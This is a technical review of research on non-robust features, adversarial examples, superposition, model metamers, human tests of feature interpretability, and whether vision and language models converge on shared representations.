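With random targets, the perturbations may also have shifted robust features slightly towards the new labels. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's connection with the label. But if each perturbation moves the feature by 0.1 towards the target, it will average 0.1 in images labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog". A network could learn the correct rule from this small difference.

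Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten simple features that were provably robust. A linear classifier that used only these features, trained on the images with random targets, reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report a total of 63.3% for this dataset. Leakage may therefore account for a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests, and more complex robust features could add to it. A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also supports this, since perturbations made for an adversarially trained network with random targets still gave a test accuracy of 25.2%.

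With permuted targets, Goh's classifier reached only 6.81% accuracy, worse than guessing. A small change to an image can't reverse a robust feature, so the robust features still pointed to the wrong class. The 43.7% is therefore much stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

The permuted experiment also makes up for a weakness in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a useless one that is easy to change can meet that definition, even though neither part is both predictive and fragile. But perturbing such a sum would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part associated with the wrong class, so a network trained on the permuted images would fail on ordinary ones.

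### Perturbations without a useful pattern

Some adversarial perturbations exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the correct answer. These perturbations, which changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

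Nakkiran repeated the permuted experiment with both kinds. After training on the special perturbations, a network gave 2.5% of test images their true class and 75.9% the next class in the list, so it had learned from what people see. After training on ordinary perturbations, the corresponding figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The 23.7% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the network still relied more on visible features than on non-robust ones. With another way of limiting the perturbation, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. How strongly a network prefers non-robust features therefore depends on the set-up.

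Nakkiran's second example shows that memorizing wrong labels can make a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even when the data contain no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple brightness rule would still work after a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. After one pass through the data, a ResNet18 was robust too. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, an adversarial change of 0.01 per pixel reversed almost every test prediction. To fit a black image labeled "white", a network has to change its answer over a very short distance, which can leave other images close to a decision boundary.

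Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial perturbations use real features, and that fixing flaws in individual networks therefore won't remove the problem.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the main experiments and estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starts and measured how much a perturbation changed the average prediction of those four. They divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests that the perturbation exploited a quirk of the attacked network, and one near 1 suggests that it changed features that all the networks use.

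On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by at most 3 of 255 levels. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8. Quirks can therefore explain many of the successful perturbations at the smallest limit, but hardly any at the largest. The score relies on separately trained networks using the same features, so it would miscount a real pattern that only one network had learned.

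The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favours weights whose loss barely changes when the weights move slightly. It reduced the share of low scores at 3 levels from 39.6% to 16.2%, but it left the average perturbation needed to change shared features at 0.013 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

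### Useful for which task?

A pattern that helps a classifier may be useless for other purposes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features with three training methods that don't use labels. One trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They used images built to contain mainly the features of an ordinary classifier or mainly those of an adversarially trained one. They then fitted a linear classifier to each trained network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

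On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.307 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method rather than "real" features.

This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature "useful" if it helps predict the labels of new photographs, and non-robust features still do that. Other training methods may favor these features less. In the opening example, using the pattern gives a classifier almost perfect accuracy, but it would reduce the squared error of a network that reconstructs pixels by less than 0.1%.

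Another result in the 2019 paper has less support from later work. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data by rebuilding each image to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images classified 48.2% of test images correctly under small perturbations, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the originals. But when Crawford and colleagues allowed changes of 8 levels per pixel, such a network classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that networks trained on the rebuilt images had gone back to using non-robust features, so changing the dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network will learn.

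### Superposition as another cause

The way a network stores its features can also make it vulnerable. Features in superposition overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an adversary can raise each feature by at most 0.1. Raising the target adds 0.1 to its reading, but raising the other 100 adds 0.5. The small effects add up because they all push in the same direction, as in the opening example. The perturbation would look like noise to a person because the features it changes have nothing to do with the target.

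Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, makes networks easier to attack. They used small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to attack, reduced the number of features they stored per dimension.

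The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set or measure the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

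Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which perturbations should work best. In their artificial task, each input is evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If class c has direction w꜀, the best way to turn class j into class k is to change each input for class c in proportion to

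w꜀ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

An input for an unrelated class will therefore change too if its direction overlaps with this difference. A standard attack found perturbations almost parallel to the predicted ones, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the evidence still favoured the original class. As two networks' directions became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%.

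Here the attack can exploit inputs that carry no information about the class it moves the prediction towards, so it doesn't need a non-robust feature in the data. The network in the opening example computes a single average, so it has no superposition, but it is still easy to fool. Either cause can therefore make a network easy to fool without the other, and Stevinson and colleagues likewise describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary.

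In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi linked the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. Elimadi used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features meant to be robust and 70 weak ones meant to be non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels.

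The experiment shows that this chain of causes is possible, but its design made the result likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, and the attack could change an input by a total of roughly 1, enough to erase them completely. The networks also reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them. Nobody has yet shown that adversarial training reduces superposition in this way in a real image classifier.

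### Medical images, scattered pixels and ordinary photographs

Non-robust features are also common in medical images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets. Networks trained on the perturbed images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers chose the targets at random, so leaked robust features may explain part of these scores.

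They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training. The corrupted images in this table include versions with blur, noise, changed contrast and heavy compression:

| Images | Training | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
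| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on normal images, just as ignoring the pixel average in the opening example would lower accuracy from 99.9% to 95%. On corrupted images, it helped in four of the five datasets. A hospital that always uses the same scanner might prefer the ordinary network, while one whose images vary in quality might not. But Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions of very small images, and training on corrupted images might narrow the gap.

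A pattern can be fairly robust and still be hard for people to identify. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from body mass index alone scored only 0.55, and those from the distribution of diseases 0.61. The networks could still predict race from cropped, noisy and filtered images, often when clinical experts could not. The researchers could not identify the pattern the networks used.

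Networks can also classify images confidently from a few scattered pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues (2021) masked 95% of each CIFAR-10 image, leaving about 51 of 1,024 pixels. Networks still classified the images confidently, although people could see nothing recognisable in what remained. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, masking leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. Such subsets were enough to reach high test accuracy, so the patterns do predict the labels in this dataset. But the researchers used a network to choose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may have carried some information about the class.

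Fragile patterns may also cause errors on ordinary photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 (10.0%), and the adversarially trained one alone was right on 2,140 (4.3%). When the researchers filtered the finest detail out of those 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly, which they take as evidence that the fine detail had misled it.

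When the misleading detail was transferred to other photographs, the ordinary network made the same mistake only 0.17% of the time, so the detail was not a pattern that worked by itself. Cropping 2% from the edges also corrected about a third of the errors, but almost as many new ones appeared in other images. Some of this could be chance. The ordinary network got all 2,140 images wrong at first, so any change could only improve its score, and two networks will always disagree about some borderline cases. Comparing two ordinary networks would show how much of the effect comes from non-robust features.

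### Patterns people can't see and patterns they overlook

People can see some of the strange patterns that networks use. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a classifier may recognise frogs by their green backgrounds. People can see the green as soon as someone points it out, and then decide whether the network should use it. Researchers usually call such a pattern a shortcut if it works in the training data but has little to do with what they wanted the network to learn.

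Pointing out the pattern in the opening example wouldn't help in the same way, because a person could read the list of 10,000 weights and check that it works but still not see the difference between the two classes in any one image. Scattered pixels are a third case, because each one is visible but the group doesn't look like anything. A feature's robustness doesn't determine which case it belongs to. For example, green backgrounds are easy to name, but a network that detects them through faint differences in colour could still be easy to fool.

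Some non-robust features may also be more meaningful to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns tied to robust features from dataset artifacts that are independent of them. A faint texture that accompanies fur might look like noise in isolation but would still be evidence of an animal, whereas an artifact of image collection or compression would not.

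The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use non-robust features in their own judgments if they could recognise them. The answer probably depends on where the pattern comes from. A doctor might want to use a faint sign of disease that no human eye can detect, but not a trace left by the scanner used for the sickest patients. High test accuracy doesn't show which of these a network relies on if the test images come from the same hospital as the training images.

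Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation that uses only features people recognise will leave out part of what produced the prediction. They argue that making explanations both understandable and accurate requires changing how networks are trained, not just how people study them afterwards.

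## Do the features inside networks match human concepts?

Researchers can also search for changes that are obvious to people but leave a network's activations the same, the reverse of adversarial perturbations. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise an object, such as lighting or viewing angle, these changes would never make a ship unrecognisable to people.

### Images with the same activations

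Most layers discard some information. If a layer outputs only the sum of two pixel values, the pairs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both give 4, so no later layer can distinguish them. The differences a layer discards are called its invariances. A good classifier needs some of them, for example to recognize a ship both at midday and at dusk.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks discard the same differences as people. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded its activations A at one layer. They then started from an image of pure noise and used gradient descent to adjust its pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed. If A′ stands for the activations of the adjusted image, each step reduced

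mismatch = ‖A′ − A‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Once the activations match at one layer, they also match at every later layer, so the network makes the same prediction. Feather and colleagues called the result a model metamer, after the term for colours that look identical but contain different wavelengths of light. They kept a metamer only if its activations were much closer to the original's than those of randomly paired images, and if the network gave it the same class.

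People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers looked like the original photographs. Recognition fell as the matched layer got deeper, and it was close to chance for the last layers of all ten image networks. The networks themselves classified these metamers about as well as the photographs. Many looked like coloured static, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for two speech networks, in a test where listeners had to pick the spoken word from a list of 793.

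Four networks trained without labels produced equally strange metamers at their last layers, so training on human labels did not cause the mismatch. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not reduce the mismatch.

The comparison is fair even though a search that starts from noise tends to find noisy images. If a network had only human invariances, people would recognise every image with matching activations, so one unrecognisable image is enough to show a difference. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a network that copied its input from layer to layer would pass perfectly without recognising anything. Metamers also differ greatly from the photographs a network normally receives, so they show what it would classify as a ship, but not which properties of a real ship it relies on.

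### A partial remedy

Adversarial training made the metamers of every image network tested easier for people to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still found metamers from late layers harder to recognise than photographs. They also chose from only 16 options, which is easier than naming an object freely.

Robustness alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the metamers of the more robust ones were not significantly more recognisable. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first version's metamers far more often.

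Robustness and recognisable metamers are logically separate properties. A robust network gives the same answer for two images that look the same to people. For a network's metamers to be recognisable, people must give the same answer for images that produce the same activations in the network. Feather told MIT News, in the article *Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do*, that "we don't really know why" adversarial training has such a large effect on metamers.

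### Features peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues showed the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to other image networks, which also generally failed to recognise them. How often people recognised a set of metamers correlated strongly with how often other networks did, at 0.86 for images and 0.94 for sounds. Layer depth explains part of this correlation, because metamers from early layers resemble the original and are easy for both people and networks to recognise.

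Two networks can classify photographs the same way but metamers differently if they use different parts of a pattern. Suppose two pixels have the same value in every photograph. One network could use the first pixel and another the second, and they would classify every photograph the same way. A metamer for the first network has to match the original image only at the first pixel, so the second network may classify it differently. Ordinary training does not favor either pixel.

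People could have similar quirks. Nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to all of a system's activations and connections, which researchers don't have for a brain. Feather and colleagues think such quirks can probably be avoided, because adversarial training and the smoother version of AlexNet reduced them.

### Can people tell what a single feature responds to?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested individual units, such as neurons, rather than a whole layer at once as metamers do. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks.

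With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on hundreds of times more images than others, but neither more parameters nor more training images made the units easier to understand. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit.

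Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this task. For two of the nine networks, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little about what the unit responds to. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could look at the weakly activating examples and rule out the new image that resembled them.

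This makes scores for different networks hard to compare. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. With the real examples, people scored 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 26 to 27 points above it for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But if we divide each gain by the largest gain possible, from the baseline to 100%, the result is about 57% for both networks.

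The control experiment therefore shows that a three-point gap on this task means little, because the advantage people get from ruling out images can differ by six points between networks. It doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand, or that larger networks are.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that had no wrong image to rule out. They tested six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, had learned to classify images from human labels. The other four were foundation models, which researchers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images paired with text.

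The researchers trained an SAE on each network's final activations to separate features that single neurons might mix. They chose 559 photographs and, for each network, took the three SAE features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. To show participants a feature, they used an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heatmaps of where it was active in the photographs.

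In the pointing task, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. The score, called localizability, depends on p, the share of the image with a lower activation than the clicked point. Let m be the same share for a point with exactly average activation. Then

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, for example, a click at p = 0.91 scores 0.85 and a click at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but uniformly random clicks would average 0.4 in this example, and less for features active only in a small area. This puts networks with such features at a disadvantage, yet they scored highest.

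In the other task, people described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its CLIP similarity to crops from the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19, and the highest scores are about 0.35. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

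| Network | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B scored higher on localizability, plausibility and agreement than all four similarly sized foundation models. But ViT-S, DINOv3 and CLIP have nearly the same localizability, and ViT-B leads the smaller ViT-S by almost as much as it leads CLIP.

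The results for DINOv2 show that people can't easily judge their own understanding. Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about those of any other network, but it ranked last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Someone who inspects a few of its features and finds a convincing name for each could overestimate how well they understand the network.

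### Are more capable networks harder to understand?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance at classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions, or telling which regions belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

The data are too sparse to establish that more capable networks have less understandable features. With six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.81 to count as significant in the analysis. For classification and labelled regions, all six correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which could reflect either chance or a real tendency. The results do count against the idea that better networks automatically become easier to understand.

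The concentration of a feature's activity within an image was a better predictor, correlating at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The features of foundation models tended to be active over large areas, mixing objects with their surroundings. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was a partial exception.

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that help with the task but make little sense to people. A more ordinary possibility is that some features, such as one for indoor scenes, are active across a whole photograph, so people know the concept but can't point to it. But the written descriptions were also less plausible, which suggests that pointing was not the only difficulty. Another possibility is that some of the tested features are products of the SAE that the network doesn't use.

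### The case for convergence

Results from six networks can't show how features will change as networks become more capable. Some researchers expect more capable networks to develop increasingly similar features because they all learn about the same world.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed one version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A sealed tank of gas contains countless molecules, but its effect on things outside depends almost entirely on a few quantities, such as its pressure and temperature, so anyone predicting what the tank will do benefits from tracking them. According to the hypothesis, many everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, so very different learners, including AI systems, should arrive at them too.

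Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, and that the models are converging on a shared "statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea that people perceive only a shadow of an ideal reality. Unlike Wentworth's hypothesis, this one is about similarity between models and doesn't require people to share the models' concepts.

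Researchers need a way to compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. They give both models the same items, for example a photograph for the vision model and its caption for the language model, and compare how each model arranges them. One common measure looks at the k nearest neighbours of each item:

neighbour overlap = average over items of (neighbours shared by both models) / k

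If both models place a beagle closest to the same ten pictures, the overlap for the beagle is 1. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of items, so it also depends on whether both models place dogs closer to cats than to lorries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of similarities match, apart from their overall scale.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the theory behind Huh and colleagues' hypothesis idealises each kind of data as a complete record of the same underlying events. Photographs and captions would then contain the same information about which events occur together, but real captions leave out most of a scene. The paper also objects that a statistical model of reality, in Huh and colleagues' sense, is not itself a representation, so a network's representations can't converge on it. This objection is to their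 description of the endpoint, and networks could still be becoming more alike.

### How size can inflate similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose two models each produce d independent random numbers for each of 1,000 items. Their CKA is then about d / (1,000 + d):

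| Dimensions in each model | Expected CKA from noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 |

More dimensions give the items more ways to line up by accident. Neighbour overlap is much less affected. For k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 10/999, or about 1%, however many dimensions the models have.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

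Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly pair one model's items with the other model's, which breaks any real connection, and compute the score again. Many repetitions show how high the score can get by chance. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that chance rarely exceeds, then

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

A CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.10. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the method also takes the maximum over layers in each shuffled run.

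After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that use the whole arrangement of items. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained well above chance, but the exact distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are close to each other.

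### One dispute, several measures

Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from measures that test different things. They order the measures by strictness. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on every item's neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Three items could lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a beagle in one model and at 1, 10 and 100 in another, and both models would still rank them in the same order of closeness.

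On this view, Huh and colleagues claimed the most demanding kind of agreement but supported it with neighbour overlap, one of the least demanding. Two representations can share neighbours even when their distances differ, so evidence of shared neighbours doesn't establish shared distances.

Shi and colleagues also question part of the corrected analysis. For LLaMA-1, a family of language models, correcting the maximum CKA over layers turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). They argue that the correction can cause this reversal, because the maximum expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the corrected trend with language-model size had the same direction as the uncorrected one. They conclude that whether models converge on the whole arrangement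 "remains open".

Shi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for another negative result. Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers compare models on many more items. But the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items and the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so with more items the models have to agree about much finer differences. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some of their tests.

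Their account explains how the earlier results can all be correct for the measures used. It is less successful at predicting what trained networks will share. Its theorems about training held in the simple models they were written for, but results from other trained networks contradicted several of its predictions.

### Untrained models can be more alike

Even real similarity between models may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, with both trained and random weights. The models' average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 with trained weights.

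They did not apply the shuffling correction, and CKA can be high by chance with only 800 problems. But neighbour overlap also ranked untrained models above trained ones, at 0.592 and 0.435. They used five neighbours, so the overlap expected by chance is less than 0.01.

Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of untrained models to their shared design. One plausible mechanism is that random layers roughly preserve the similarities in their input. Two problems with many words in common would then have similar representations throughout both models, although neither model has learned anything about language. Training can make these representations less similar, for instance if only one of the problems contains the word "not".

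This weakens the inference from similarity to shared knowledge. It doesn't refute the claim about model size, because trained models could first move apart and then become more alike as they grow. The size of the gap is also uncertain. For the same trained models, the paper gives average CKAs of 0.830 on problems most of them solved and 0.897 on problems most of them failed, both far above 0.612, so the score evidently depends a lot on which layers and problems go into it.

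The higher similarity on failed problems is surprising if models become alike by representing reality accurately. Mathematics was an exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest, but have not tested, that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

They also split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models may therefore encode a question similarly but process it differently afterward. If so, an explanation of how one model encodes a question would be more likely to apply to another model than an explanation of how it reaches an answer.

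### Concepts that people don't have

Other researchers expect capable models to develop concepts that are unfamiliar to people. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, held an early version of this view. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary Evan Hubinger published that year, Olah expected models to become harder to interpret as they improve, then easier, then harder again. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled approximations. Better models develop clearer concepts, until they reach about human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to remain clear but become increasingly "alien".

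The evidence was that InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called the summary "pretty accurate" and applied the idea to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person. Olah guessed it must have concepts human players lack, but hoped people could learn them with enough effort.

In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan found the evidence from image classifiers weak, because researchers did not know how the networks computed these apparent concepts and images optimised to activate a neuron often looked bizarre. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, neuroscientists still can't identify people's ordinary concepts from the wiring of their brains.

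Later experiments don't clearly support Olah's curve. Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer networks they tested was easier to understand than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). This is evidence against steady improvement, at least for single units. Foundation models scored lower, but their features tended to be spread out and hard to pin down, which doesn't match the clear features Olah expected in the alien phase. It is also unclear where human level lies for a network that classifies images well and does little else.

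*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) introduces the term "xeno-representations" for features that people have no adequate concept for. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can interpret, then the xeno-representations are everything in M that is not in H.

They argue that researchers would tend to miss such features even if they were common. A probe needs labels, so someone must already have the concept it is meant to detect. Researchers still tend to judge methods that don't need labels as successful when people can name the features they find. Finding mostly familiar concepts may therefore reflect the search methods as much as the models. This is a good reason not to treat the familiar features as a representative sample, but it doesn't show what the other features are like.

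### What the counting argument shows

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. A model's state at any layer is a list of activations, and any set of possible states defines a property, that of belonging to the set. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that the properties are uncountable, meaning that no infinite list could contain them all. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so an infinite list can contain all of them, and some properties must therefore have no description.

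Real networks have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The argument is then about how long the descriptions have to be. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so they can cover at most about one property in 17 million. Most of the other properties have no description much shorter than a list that marks each state as in or out.

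The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to ten light switches, which have the same number of states and properties. Hardly any of those properties matter to how the lights work. A network with random weights has as many possible properties as a trained network of the same design, so we can't use the count to determine whether training produces features that people lack concepts for. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary, and that it is an empirical question whether models use any that people can't interpret.

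The version with infinitely many states is even further from the properties that models use. If a later layer produces a high output for some states and a low output for others, its formula and weights are a finite description of that distinction. Any distinction that a real network computes has such a description, because the network's weights take up a finite amount of memory. So no real network can compute a property that has no finite description.

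In practice, a description has to be short and familiar enough for a person to use. The small Inception network's parameters take up about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. Those bits describe everything the network computes, but nobody can learn a concept by reading them. A short description can fail too. The weighted average of 10,000 pixels is easy to describe, but a person can't see it in an image.

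Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for features that researchers can find repeatedly, that have a consistent effect on the model's behaviour when changed, and whose descriptions remain vague or contradictory. This would identify features worth studying, but it can't easily separate a feature that no human concept fits from one that nobody has described well yet. The third condition depends on current methods of description, and people sometimes learn new concepts, as Olah hoped they would for AlphaGo Zero. A feature that counts as a xeno-representation now could therefore stop counting as one later.

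### Shared features can still be unintelligible

Even if capable models did converge, we couldn't infer that people would understand them. The usual similarity measures compare how models arrange a set of items, not what the arrangement means. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves its centered kernel alignment (CKA) and neighbour overlap with other models unchanged, even if it turns neurons with clear meanings into mixtures of those meanings. Two models could therefore get a perfect similarity score even if nobody could interpret any neuron in either one.

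Separately trained image classifiers often share non-robust features, even though people can't see them. This is consistent with the argument for convergence, which predicts that models will share useful patterns, since a pattern can be useful even if people can't see it.

Similarity between models also doesn't show what a shared feature represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state is active when a dog is present and sometimes when a horse is present in bad light. It could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or anything that looks like a dog in that light. Finding exactly the same pattern of activity in a second model would not show which interpretation is right. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to find out how the rest of the model uses the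 state, and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

Convergence would be better evidence that people can understand networks' features if the comparison included people. Colin and colleagues measured how well each network's similarities matched human judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of broad judgements like this, networks that matched people more closely also had more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85. Correlations on a second dataset were weaker, between 0.6 and 0.71, and were not significant with six networks. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not predict how understandable a network's features were.

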